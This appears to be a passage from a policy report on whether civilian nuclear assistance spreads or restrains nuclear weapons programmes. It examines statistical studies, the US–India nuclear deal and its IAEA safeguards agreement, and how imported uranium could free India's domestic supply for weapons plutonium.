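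These are large effects for a small programme, as the IAEA spent only about $6.6 million on fuel-cycle projects in 2010. But cheap help can be useful to a weapons programme. A former IAEA inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the Agency's projects had helped to develop. Other governments had little information on which to base an objection. US officials flagged 1,565 projects as possible proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, and for 97% of them the IAEA had supplied only a title.

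Brown and Kaplow also put Fuhrmann's count of bilateral agreements into their model, where it had no significant association with weapons programmes. This is a partial check on his result rather than a replication, because their data leave out the years before 1972, when several countries began weapons programmes, and they did not test his argument that help matters most for countries under threat.

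### Who asks for help, and who gets it

None of these comparisons comes from an experiment. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so countries that receive help may be more likely to have weapons programmes even if the help doesn't change their plans.

Suppose civilian nuclear help has no effect on whether a country wants nuclear weapons. Ten of 100 countries want them, and eight of those ten obtain help, as do 36 of the other 90. Of the 44 countries with help, 18% want weapons, compared with under 4% of the 56 without it. A researcher who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that help makes countries five times as likely to want weapons.

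Researchers try to deal with this by comparing countries with similar wealth, industry and enemies. Brown and Kaplow also controlled for a general interest in nuclear technology, measured by whether a country produced nuclear electricity and how many other IAEA projects it had. They found that fuel-cycle projects predicted the start of a weapons programme three years later, though only at the 10% significance level, which is weaker than the usual 5%. The projects did not predict whether an existing programme would continue three years later. Brown and Kaplow took this as a sign that help encourages states to start programmes, and that states with existing programmes seek help.

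That reading is plausible, but the order of events does not prove it. A government may consider building a bomb for many years before it takes the steps that researchers use to date the start of a programme. If it asks for uranium projects during that time, the help will appear to come before its interest in a bomb.

Suppliers also choose which countries to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that they sign agreements for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an alliance, and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guides them. In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he also tested whether oil-producing countries were more likely to get help and found no significant support for this.

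This could bias the results in either direction. An ally may need its own bomb less because a stronger country protects it, or it may have more reason to want one because it faces the enemy that made the alliance necessary. Strategic supply is also a problem for the claim about persuasion, because if governments give reactors to their friends, other countries have less reason to believe that giving up weapons will earn them reactors.

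### Power reactors

Miller studied whether countries that build or operate nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. Unlike Fuhrmann, he left out research reactors and agreements that led to no construction. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. His percentages imply 15 starts in total.

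| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Any sign here that power stations are dangerous depends on three weapons programmes that began when a country was building a reactor but had none running. Iran is a doubtful case, because its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq, when work on its reactor had stopped. In Miller's simplest model, the probability of getting so large a difference by chance rises from 9% to 26% when Iran is left out.

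After Miller took account of income and industry, countries with a nuclear energy programme had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine main models with different measures and controls, and in seven of them energy programmes slightly reduced the odds. None of the nine effects was statistically significant by the usual standard.

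A null result from 15 events is weak evidence that there is no effect, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power. His data show no sign of a large effect, but they could easily miss a moderate one. Positive findings also call for caution because there are so few cases. Miller notes that researchers have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, which is a lot given how few weapons programmes there have been.

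He also checked whether an energy programme helps a country finish a bomb. Of nine countries that had one during their weapons programme, four succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that did not (38%). North Korea is hard to classify, because an international consortium began building power reactors there but never finished them. Counting it as a country with an energy programme changes the success rates to 50% with one and 29% without, so most of the difference can depend on how one country is classified.

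Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings can both be true, because they studied different kinds of help. CIRUS was a research reactor, which Fuhrmann's study covers but Miller's measure does not. A research reactor or a training course gives engineers useful experience, and losing access to it later does little damage to the economy. A power programme also trains engineers, but it can leave a country dependent on foreign fuel. Miller suggests that the political effect of this dependence roughly cancels the technical effect of the training.

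### Detection and dependence

Part of his explanation is that a nuclear power programme attracts attention, because it involves buying equipment from foreign companies, has large visible sites and usually comes with safeguards. A weapons programme without power stations can be much easier to hide, as Iraq's was. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there, and thought Iraq's chances of a nuclear capability by the 1990s depended on importing a reactor. Iraq went on to develop uranium enrichment in secret.

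Miller tested the point with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in 52% of the assessments of countries without a nuclear energy programme, but in only 15% of those of countries with one. They were not much more accurate overall about countries with energy programmes, because they overestimated progress in 48% of those assessments, compared with 15% of the others. Energy programmes made analysts more suspicious, sometimes wrongly. The sample may be skewed, since governments choose which documents to declassify.

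Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme also faced American sanctions more often, in 29% of years compared with 9% for those without one. A power programme makes sanctions more painful because only a few countries can supply what it needs. In 2017, 31 countries were operating nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and eleven of those belonged to the NSG.

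Taiwan provides the clearest evidence that such dependence can change a government's decision. It imported over 80% of its energy in the 1970s and was building nuclear power stations that would run on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American objections to the island's nuclear activities, most said Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. The United States made similar threats to South Korea, and Canada said it would withhold power reactors unless Seoul dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

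But both also relied on the United States for defence, and Washington threatened that support as well. Miller presents them as easy cases for his argument, along with Japan and Sweden, because all four countries were friendly to the United States. The two cases show that a fuel cut-off can add to other pressure, but not that it would have been enough by itself.

In other cases, the threat of sanctions was missing or not credible. France used the same reactors for electricity and weapons plutonium, and the United States imposed no sanctions. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue even if they stopped their weapons programme, because many of the governments imposing them also objected to apartheid. The United States did sanction India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived the penalties when other strategic aims seemed more important. Dependence therefore restrains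 a country only if the supplier is willing to cut it off and the country expects supply to resume once it complies. The country must also lack a good substitute. China has its own chip industry, so its position is closer to India's than to Taiwan's.

Even successful restraint can leave a country close to having a bomb. Miller cites data on 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programmes, that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. He reasonably argues that this is much better than 21 nuclear arsenals, but those countries kept the option of building weapons under a later government.

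### Whether the offer changed what states accepted

Supporters of the exchange most need to show that offers of help persuaded states to accept inspection or forgo weapons, and none of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would require knowing which states would have refused inspection or built weapons if nobody had offered them help. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. The offer of help may have persuaded some of them, while others probably never wanted a bomb.

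Brown and Kaplow found that NPT members were not significantly less likely than other countries to pursue weapons. They caution against concluding that the treaty has no effect, because states choose whether to join, and their model does not explain that choice.

Sweden is the best evidence that civilian nuclear help can persuade a country not to build weapons. In the late 1940s it designed its nuclear energy programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons, using natural uranium and heavy water. The United States kept enriched uranium cheap, partly to draw countries towards light-water reactors, whose fuel came with American inspections. By 1963 Swedish energy officials had concluded that these reactors made more financial sense. This gave Sweden a commercial reason to accept an arrangement that made a weapons programme harder. Sweden also had other reasons to give up the bomb, so cheap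 fuel does not fully explain its decision.

The evidence is strongest that civilian help can provide some of the means to build a bomb, as it did in India. The statistics give moderate support to the broader view that fuel-cycle help and general cooperation make weapons programmes more likely, but selection could explain part of the association, and power stations show no clear effect. There is also moderate support for the view that dependence on imported fuel restrains friendly countries, but much less that it would restrain a rival. A few convincing cases show that persuasion can work, but there is no good estimate of how often it does.

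## The US–India deal and the separation of civilian from military facilities

The US–India deal is a useful case of what an offer of supply can obtain, because the two governments wrote down what each would do for the other. By 2005 India had tested nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the NPT for 35 years. Under the deal, which took effect in 2008, India agreed to let IAEA inspectors into some of its reactors, including eight it had built itself, which no foreign supplier had a right to inspect. In return, the United States persuaded the other nuclear exporters to trade with India again. India kept its weapons and accepted no limit on making more.

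### What each government wanted

In 2006, India's 15 power reactors supplied only 2.8% of its electricity. Boese's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* identifies the country's dwindling uranium supply as the main obstacle to expanding both its power and weapons programmes. India had difficulty importing uranium because the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) required comprehensive safeguards, which India could not accept without giving up its weapons.

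India also wanted recognition. Rust (2008), in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards*, writes that India had long tried to change the export rules to gain acceptance as a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. Rust had spent 29 years in the US arms control agency and was critical of the deal, but his account fits how India described its aims. In the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, India offered to accept the same responsibilities, and expected the same benefits, as "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology, such as the United States".

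President George W. Bush sought to end the ban on nuclear trade with India as part of an effort to build a closer partnership. According to Rust, his administration knew it had little chance of winning an exemption unless India made some new commitment against proliferation. American negotiators sought stronger terms, such as safeguards on every reactor that produced electricity or a halt to making fissile material for weapons. India refused, and the Americans settled for inspection of part of the civilian programme.

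### From the joint statement to entry into force

On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the exchange in a joint statement. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian and military facilities in phases, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, voluntarily place them under its safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol covering them.

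India also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries without it, bring its export controls into line with the NSG's, and support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. According to its Ministry of External Affairs, India had fulfilled these commitments by the following year, some of them by continuing existing policy. The main new concession was to open more facilities to inspection.

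Indian officials disagreed about which facilities to place under safeguards. Ramachandran records in *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards* that Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, publicly ruled out safeguards on the prototype breeder reactor and the research centre at Kalpakkam. The foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, argued that it made no sense to keep civilian facilities off the safeguards list if India wanted wide international cooperation. India kept the breeder off the list, as Kakodkar wanted.

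In February 2006, days before Bush visited New Delhi, Singh told parliament that India would declare reactors with 65% of its thermal nuclear capacity to be civilian. The United States accepted that figure on 2 March, when the two governments completed the separation plan. The plan set out which nuclear facilities India would declare civilian and open to inspection, and when. India did accept the US demand that safeguards be permanent once applied.

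The deal then went to Congress. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the United States must have a formal agreement with a country, known as a 123 agreement, before it can make major nuclear exports there. India could not meet all the usual conditions for one. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, allowed the president to waive several of these conditions for India, but Congress had to vote again before any agreement could take effect.

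The two governments announced on 27 July 2007 that they had agreed on the text. It gave India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided that India built a new reprocessing plant for safeguarded material and the two sides agreed on procedures. Rust notes that the Bush administration was criticised because no other trading partner, including long-standing allies in the NPT, had received such favourable terms on reprocessing and fuel.

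The remaining approvals came quickly in 2008. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August. In September the NSG exempted India from some of its export guidelines, so India could import nuclear goods without accepting comprehensive safeguards. Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September. Congress waived the usual requirement of at least 30 days of consultation before committee hearings. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate approved it by 86 to 13 on 1 October. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008.

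American companies still could not get export licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the president first had to certify that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that its declaration to the IAEA was consistent with the separation plan. President Barack Obama did so in February 2010. France and Russia had signed their own agreements with India before the American one took effect. By 2012 the French company AREVA had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium to India. American companies had not begun nuclear trade there and were worried about a 2010 Indian law that could make reactor suppliers liable for accidents.

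### The separation plan

The plan dealt mainly with the 22 thermal power reactors (reactors that use slow neutrons) that India was operating or building in 2006. India agreed to declare 14 of them civilian and phase in safeguards by 2014. The 22 did not include two breeder reactors, which use fast neutrons.

| Reactors in 2006 | Number | Before the plan | Under the plan |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2 and Rajasthan 1–2 | 4 | Under safeguards | Civilian, under safeguards |
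| Kudankulam 1–2, which Russia was building | 2 | Due to come under safeguards | Civilian, under safeguards |
| Indian heavy-water reactors of 220 MW each | 8 | No safeguards | Civilian, under safeguards by 2014 |
| Other thermal power reactors | 8 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Breeder reactors at Kalpakkam | 2 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

India already had inspectors at some plants because suppliers had required them in individual deals. An IAEA list of legal agreements includes one from 1988 for a Soviet-supplied power station and another from 1989 for French-supplied nuclear material.

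The Indian government emphasised that the share of its thermal capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%. This makes the concession look larger than it was, because the two Kudankulam reactors, at 1,000 MW each, accounted for more than half of the added capacity and would have come under safeguards even without the plan. Boese counts the net gain as eight reactors.

Those eight are the most important part of the exchange because India had built them without accepting any supplier's conditions. It opened them to safeguards because it wanted foreign fuel and technology for its programme as a whole. The Indian case shows that a state will sometimes make the kind of concession a chip agreement would need in order to cover chips made in China.

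India separated its facilities on its own terms, defining a civilian facility as one that India itself had determined was not relevant to its "strategic programme", the official term for its nuclear weapons work. The overriding test was whether IAEA inspection would harm national security. India would also exclude a facility with no normal weapons role if it stood within a larger site of strategic importance. This rule may explain why the power reactors at Kalpakkam, where India was building its breeder, stayed off the civilian list.

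Supplying electricity to the public did not make a reactor civilian either. The government called connection to the grid irrelevant, arguing that any reactor might need the grid to run smoothly. It also said that India's weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power, so many facilities served both purposes. This overlap was consistent with Bhabha's original aims and made separation difficult. It also meant that no outsider could check whether India had drawn the line correctly, because the line depended on India's future military plans.

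The government gave a different reason for excluding the two breeders, which run on plutonium and can convert uranium-238 into more plutonium than they use. It said in 2006 that the technology was still at the research stage and would take time to mature. The larger breeder started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, as Khaleej Times' *Explained* (2026) reports, so that argument is now weaker. India promised safeguards on future civilian breeders and reserved the right to decide which ones were civilian.

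The plan also covered facilities that do not generate electricity, with widely varying amounts of inspection:

- India would shut down CIRUS, the reactor behind its 1974 test, in 2010, but would not place it under safeguards before then.
- It would move the French-supplied fuel core of another research reactor, APSARA, out of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and make it available for safeguards.
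- It would open parts of the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, which makes reactor fuel, and two storage pools for spent fuel.
- It would allow safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant only during particular processing runs.
- It would call three heavy-water plants civilian but keep inspectors out, because it considered them irrelevant to safeguards. It said the same of nine research institutions, including a medical centre and an institute of mathematics.

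Some facilities labeled civilian were therefore not subject to inspection. The plan also excluded spent fuel that India had already accumulated outside safeguards. Boese reports that this fuel held enough plutonium for more than 1,000 weapons.

### How a facility comes under safeguards

India carried out its promise through the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), or INFCIRC/754. The agreement is item-specific but unusually broad. At India's request, it works as an umbrella agreement, so India can add facilities over time without negotiating a new agreement for each.

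The annex for listing civilian facilities was blank when India and the IAEA signed the safeguards agreement in February 2009. Under paragraph 13, India had to file a declaration of those facilities only after the agreement entered into force and India determined that conditions were right. Paragraph 14(a) lets India choose which facilities to offer for safeguards "on the basis of its sole determination". Safeguards on each facility begin the day the IAEA receives India's notification.

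India promised in its separation plan to place 14 reactors under safeguards, but that number does not appear in its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so the agency could not have demanded them under the agreement. If India had filed a declaration inconsistent with the plan, the remedy lay with the United States, whose president could not have certified India for American exports.

India has much less freedom to remove a facility from safeguards. Under paragraph 32, safeguards end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that the facility is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both sides agree to terminate it. Paragraph 29 also ties termination to a policy document the IAEA has used since 1973.

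The preamble raises one doubt about permanence, because it says India may take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Board that the agreement had indefinite duration, but he also described the preamble as an integral part of it. India's Department of Atomic Energy added to the uncertainty in *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), where it assured a member of parliament that the agreement had "adequate provisions" for ending safeguards at a facility. But the operative paragraphs do not allow India to end safeguards alone while the facility remains usable.

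### Safeguards that follow the material

Besides listed facilities, paragraph 11 of the agreement covers material and equipment that India imports under an arrangement requiring safeguards, and any nuclear material that India produces or processes using any of these. Plutonium from a listed reactor therefore stays under safeguards after it leaves the site.

Paragraph 11(f) applies safeguards to an unlisted facility only while it is producing, processing, using or storing safeguarded items. If India wants to send spent fuel from a listed reactor to an unlisted reprocessing plant, paragraph 14(b) again leaves the decision to India alone, but India must notify the IAEA and wait until the Agency has arranged safeguards at the plant. If the plant also holds unsafeguarded fuel, India and the Agency may agree to limit inspections to the storage area until the safeguarded fuel moves into the rest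 of the plant.

Where possible, staff process and measure safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel separately. If that is impossible, inspectors follow the whole processing run, and India and the IAEA agree which part of the output remains under safeguards. Once no safeguarded material is left in the plant, inspection stops, and India may use the same equipment to separate plutonium for weapons.

This is a much weaker arrangement than permanent inspection of the plant, although the plutonium stays under safeguards. The IAEA accounts for the safeguarded material but has no claim on the machinery. Paragraph 5 reinforces this division by requiring the IAEA not to interfere with India's use of material, equipment or technology that India has produced or acquired independently of the agreement "for its own purposes", which can include weapons.

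### Exchanging and exempting material

The agreement also has rules for material that moves between safeguarded and unsafeguarded uses. Some are stricter than others, though the rules can look like loopholes.

Paragraph 25 concerns plutonium that comes under safeguards only because India made it with safeguarded material. If safeguarded material contains less than 30% of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, safeguards apply only to a matching share of the new plutonium. For example, if safeguarded fuel supplies 20% of these isotopes in an unlisted reactor that makes 50 kg of plutonium, 10 kg is subject to safeguards and 40 kg is exempt. At 30% or more, none is exempt. A supplier that objects to this mixing could forbid it in its own agreement with India.

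Paragraph 26 allows the IAEA to suspend safeguards while India transfers small amounts for processing or research. The limit is one "effective kilogram" of fissile material at any time. For plutonium, this means 1 kg, an eighth of the significant quantity. For uranium, the agreement multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so the limit for 5% uranium is 400 kg:

400 kg × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 effective kilogram

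Under paragraph 27, the IAEA can agree to suspend safeguards for up to six months on plutonium in spent fuel that is going for reprocessing. In exchange, India must put an equal weight of uranium-235 under safeguards, in uranium enriched to at least 90%. Matching by weight is generous to India, because 8 kg of plutonium is one significant quantity, while 8 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is only about a third of one. Safeguards return to the plutonium when the exchange ends.

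Paragraph 30(d) permits permanent exchanges under stricter rules. India must normally substitute the same element, with at least as much fissionable material by weight and in a similar or higher concentration, so it cannot exchange low-grade plutonium for an equal weight of much higher-grade plutonium. India may legally move plutonium from a safeguarded reactor into its unsafeguarded stock if it replaces that plutonium under these rules. A supplier can therefore be sure that the amount under safeguards has not fallen, but not that all the plutonium from its own fuel is still included.

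The IAEA took these exchange rules for India from its older general rules for item-specific safeguards, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. ElBaradei likewise told the Board that the provisions for ending safeguards followed long-standing principles. The unusual features of the India agreement were its link to fuel supply and its use of the old system for a large part of a nuclear-armed state's domestic industry.

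### Comparison with comprehensive safeguards

Unlike a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, India chooses which of its peaceful facilities to open to IAEA inspection, and this affects what the agency can conclude.

| | Comprehensive safeguards | India's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Material in listed facilities, safeguarded imports, and material made with either |
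| Choice of domestic facilities | None | India decides |
| A secret enrichment plant | A breach | No breach, unless it uses safeguarded items |
| Making nuclear weapons | Forbidden by the NPT | Forbidden only with safeguarded items |
| Way out | The state can leave the NPT on three months' notice | India and the IAEA must agree that a listed facility is no longer usable |

For 31 states that had comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol in 2024, the IAEA concluded that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its conclusion for India covered only the material, facilities and other items under its safeguards. The IAEA could therefore reach the same conclusion about India every year while the country's arsenal grew.

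Despite the language of the 2005 statement, India did not receive quite the same treatment as the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. Its terms are stricter in one respect, because those states may withdraw material from safeguards, while India cannot simply take a listed reactor back for military use.

India's Additional Protocol does less than the standard version to bring the country's safeguards closer to comprehensive ones. In 2005 India promised a protocol only for its civilian facilities, and it entered into force in July 2014, after years of delay under Singh. World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014) says it covers a list of facilities agreed in 2008 and supports sharing more information about power plants and fuel work.

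The standard protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities in a country that has promised to have none. India has made no such promise, so a military enrichment plant there is legal and outside the agreement. The IAEA can use the Indian protocol to learn more about the civilian programme, but not to conclude that all of India's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

### What India has opened

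India completed the list of 14 reactors on time. An updated annex to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) gives the date India notified the agency of each facility. The six reactors that were already under safeguards or due for them joined the list in October 2009, along with Rajasthan 5 and 6. Rajasthan 3 and 4 and Kakrapar 1 and 2 followed in 2010. Narora 1 and 2 were the last, in December 2014.

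Other parts of the plan took longer. India had promised to open the spent-fuel pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan by 2009. It listed the Tarapur pool in December 2012, and the 2020 annex has no separate entry for the one at Rajasthan.

India has also added reactors beyond the original 14: Kakrapar 3 and 4 in 2017, Kudankulam 3 and 4 in 2018, and Rajasthan 7 and 8 in 2019. By August 2020 the list contained 29 facilities, including 20 power reactors. The IAEA published a further addition in January 2023, so the list now contains at least 30 facilities and may include more than 20 reactors.

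Some of the listed reactors are not operating. IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026) gives the official total for August 2026 as 24 operating power reactors with a combined capacity of 8.78 GW. Safeguards cover 16 of them and exclude eight, which are Tarapur 3 and 4 and the reactors at Kaiga and Kalpakkam. Two of the excluded reactors have a capacity of 540 MW each and the other six 220 MW each, so safeguards cover about 73% of operating capacity, more than the 65% that India promised.

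The safeguarded total is still rising. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026) reports that Rajasthan 8 started its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026 and should enter commercial operation within months. India had put the reactor on the safeguards list almost seven years earlier.

Four of the six later additions, Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7 and 8, are Indian designs. India could have kept them outside safeguards but chose to include them, probably because a reactor under safeguards can use imported uranium. This suggests that the exchange continued to influence India's choices after the original deal.

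### More inspection without a cap on weapons

Supporters of the deal can point to a large increase in inspection. IAEA safeguards covered 19% of India's thermal nuclear capacity in 2006 and cover nearly three-quarters of its operating capacity today. India had rejected the NPT since 1968, so a refusal to trade was unlikely to produce comprehensive safeguards. Without the deal, the eight domestic reactors would probably have stayed closed to inspectors.

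Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, said in 2006 that India could build new military facilities but predicted that most growth would be civilian. So far he has been right about power reactors. Four beyond the original 22 have started up, all under safeguards, though the new breeder reactor is not safeguarded.

Critics objected that the United States had rewarded India for acquiring nuclear weapons without obtaining a limit on them. Boese put the Indian arsenal at an estimated 50 to 100 weapons in 2006. Both governments acknowledged that the deal did not cap the arsenal. Singh told parliament that there would be "no capping of our strategic program" and no restriction on building new facilities for it, and Burns agreed that the deal would not affect India's weapons programme.

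Rust also worried about the precedent, because India got the nuclear trade that NPT members saw as their reward for giving up the right to nuclear weapons. Before the deal, neither Pakistan nor Israel had sought a similar exemption, and Washington had not considered giving one even to Israel, a close friend. He thought the United States could have improved relations with India in other ways.

The share of reactors under inspection is a poor guide to how much the deal restricted India's weapons options. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that India has separated 0.4 tonnes of plutonium from the spent fuel of safeguarded heavy-water reactors and 9.9 ± 5.3 tonnes from that of unsafeguarded ones. Safeguards therefore cover only about 3% to 8% of this plutonium, and the figures exclude the stock India made specifically for weapons. The eight domestic reactors can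 no longer add to the unsafeguarded stock. This is a real restriction, but India chose those reactors because it had decided that its weapons programme could do without them.

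## How imports for civilian use can free domestic capacity for weapons

Imported fuel could help India's weapons programme without anyone breaking the deal. India's power stations and weapons reactors had long drawn on the same domestic uranium. When a power station switches to imported uranium, India can use the domestic uranium the station would have burned for other purposes, including making plutonium for bombs. Freed capacity means domestic resources that a state can put to military use because imports now meet its civilian needs.

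When a state diverts material, it takes it out of safeguards for a forbidden purpose, and inspectors have a chance of noticing that it is missing. When imports free domestic capacity instead, the foreign fuel goes into the reactor named in the contract, inspectors count it there, and the IAEA's accounts balance. The military uses domestic uranium that was never in those accounts, so more seals and cameras at the power station would not help.

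One of the main objections American critics raised to the U.S.-Indian nuclear deal was that foreign fuel for safeguarded reactors would let India use more of its own uranium for weapons material. Kimball (2006) gave this warning in *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity*. Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, a book-length reply to the critics, quotes a forecast by Joseph Cirincione of the Center for American Progress that India could increase its production from six to ten bombs a year to several dozen.

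Importing uranium for civilian use can help a weapons programme expand only if both uses draw on the same domestic supply and a shortage of uranium is limiting the weapons programme.

### India's uranium shortage

In 2008 Arms Control Today estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes of natural uranium a year and mined about 300. Power reactors needed 430 tonnes and the military 45. Of the military's share, 35 tonnes went to CIRUS and Dhruva, the two reactors that made weapons-grade plutonium, and 10 went to a plant that enriched uranium for submarine fuel. India had covered the gap from stocks it built up when it had fewer reactors. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) projected that those stocks would run out by 2007 unless India imported uranium or generated less electricity.

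New reactors would soon add another 140 tonnes a year to demand. The deal would reduce demand for Indian uranium, because India could buy foreign uranium for the reactors it placed under safeguards. Mian and colleagues estimated that these purchases would free about 300 tonnes of Indian uranium a year. The table gives the figures from Arms Control Today, assuming mining stayed at its 2008 level.

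| Tonnes of uranium a year | 2008 | With the new reactors, no imports | With the new reactors and imports, by 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Military use | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Power reactors using Indian uranium | 430 | 570 | just over 300 |
| Total demand | 475 | 615 | about 350 |
| Mined in India | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shortfall | 175 | 315 | about 50 |

On these figures, imports would end most of the shortage, but India would also need new mines to have a surplus. The most likely site, in the Nalgonda district, could yield 100 to 200 tonnes a year, but local people feared for their health and the state government had not approved it. If the mine had opened, India would have had 50 to 150 tonnes to spare with imports, but would still have been short without them.

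The effect of imports also depends on who bears the shortage. According to Arms Control Today, India kept its two weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, fully fuelled for several years while it cut electricity production. Once the military had taken its 45 tonnes of uranium, 255 tonnes remained for power stations that needed 430. Electricity users therefore bore the whole shortage, and imports would help them first because the weapons reactors already had as much uranium as they could use.

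This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument. Senator Sam Nunn, whom Tellis quotes, made the more careful argument that imports would spare India from choosing between electricity and weapons. A government that always fuels its weapons reactors first still gives up some electricity to do so, and foreign uranium prevents that loss. How much this matters depends on whether India would ever have found the loss too great. By 2008, it had already accepted the loss for several years.

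### Weapons plutonium from power reactors

Imports could matter more if India wanted to make weapons plutonium in its power reactors as well. Mian and colleagues examined how much more weapons plutonium India could make this way in the heavy-water reactors that the deal left outside safeguards.

Making weapons-grade plutonium in a power reactor depends on burn-up, the amount of energy extracted from each tonne of fuel. Power station operators want high burn-up because it makes the fuel last, while weapons programmes remove the fuel early. Indian power reactors ran at about 7,000 megawatt-days per tonne, and weapons-grade plutonium requires about 1,000. The same reactor can run at either level, but at the lower one it uses fuel about seven times as fast.

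Take one 220 MW reactor. Tellis calculates that it produces about 202,500 megawatt-days of heat in a year and assumes a normal burn-up of 6,700. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, gives a yield of 0.9 kg of weapons-grade plutonium per tonne of fuel at low burn-up. Together these figures give:

Normal running: 202,500 ÷ 6,700 = 30 tonnes of uranium a year

Low burn-up: 202,500 ÷ 1,000 = about 203 tonnes of uranium a year

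Plutonium at low burn-up: 203 × 0.9 = about 180 kg a year

India's two weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, together made about 32 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. One converted power reactor could make more than five times as much, but it would use two-thirds of all the uranium India mined. India could hardly spare that much while its power stations were short of fuel, but it might if they ran on imported fuel. Tellis considers it more realistic to run only a quarter of the core at low burn-up. That would take about 43 tonnes of extra uranium a year and yield about 46 kg of plutonium, still more than CIRUS and Dhruva made together.

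Rajaraman, a New Delhi physicist who had co-written the 2006 study, thought India was unlikely to do this. He argued that the machines that load fuel into these reactors could not work fast enough, and that a government that wanted more plutonium could instead build another weapons reactor outside safeguards, as the deal allowed. He called the argument about freed uranium "not completely convincing". His fuel-loading objection is weaker against Tellis's quarter-core version, which needs less than two and a half times the normal fuel supply.

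### The breeder

Mian and colleagues also estimated the output of the prototype breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, a bigger potential source. A blanket of uranium surrounds its plutonium core, and new plutonium forms there. The breeder can use reactor-grade plutonium, the mixture of isotopes found in ordinary spent fuel, in its core while producing weapons-grade plutonium, which bomb designers prefer, in the blanket.

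Rajaraman estimated that the reactor needs 1,910 kg of reactor-grade plutonium to start and could then produce about 144 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Together with 23 kg from Dhruva, this would raise India's annual production from 32 kg to 167 kg, enough for about 33 warheads. He expected production to reach this level soon after 2011.

None of that increase requires imported uranium. Dhruva uses only about 21 tonnes a year, and the breeder's blanket can use depleted uranium, which India has plenty of from reprocessing. Imports would therefore free almost nothing that the breeder needs. Rajaraman writes that the deal could have prevented the increase only by placing the breeder under safeguards, which the United States failed to obtain in the separation plan.

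### Less unsafeguarded plutonium, or more?

Supporters of the deal could point out that India's production of plutonium outside safeguards was expected to fall. Arms Control Today estimated that it would peak at about 2,000 kg a year and then drop to about 1,250 kg by 2015, as eight reactors came under inspection. Rajaraman estimated a slightly larger fall, to 1,140 kg. Nearly all of this is reactor-grade plutonium in spent fuel, and India would have to reprocess the fuel before using the plutonium.

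Critics could cite the same estimate, because the remaining 1,250 kg a year is more than 150 significant quantities. Reactor-grade plutonium can be used to make a bomb, though a less reliable one, and India reportedly used some in a 1998 test. The deal also left the older plutonium outside safeguards. That stock was about 13 tonnes by mid-2007, several times what the breeder needed to start.

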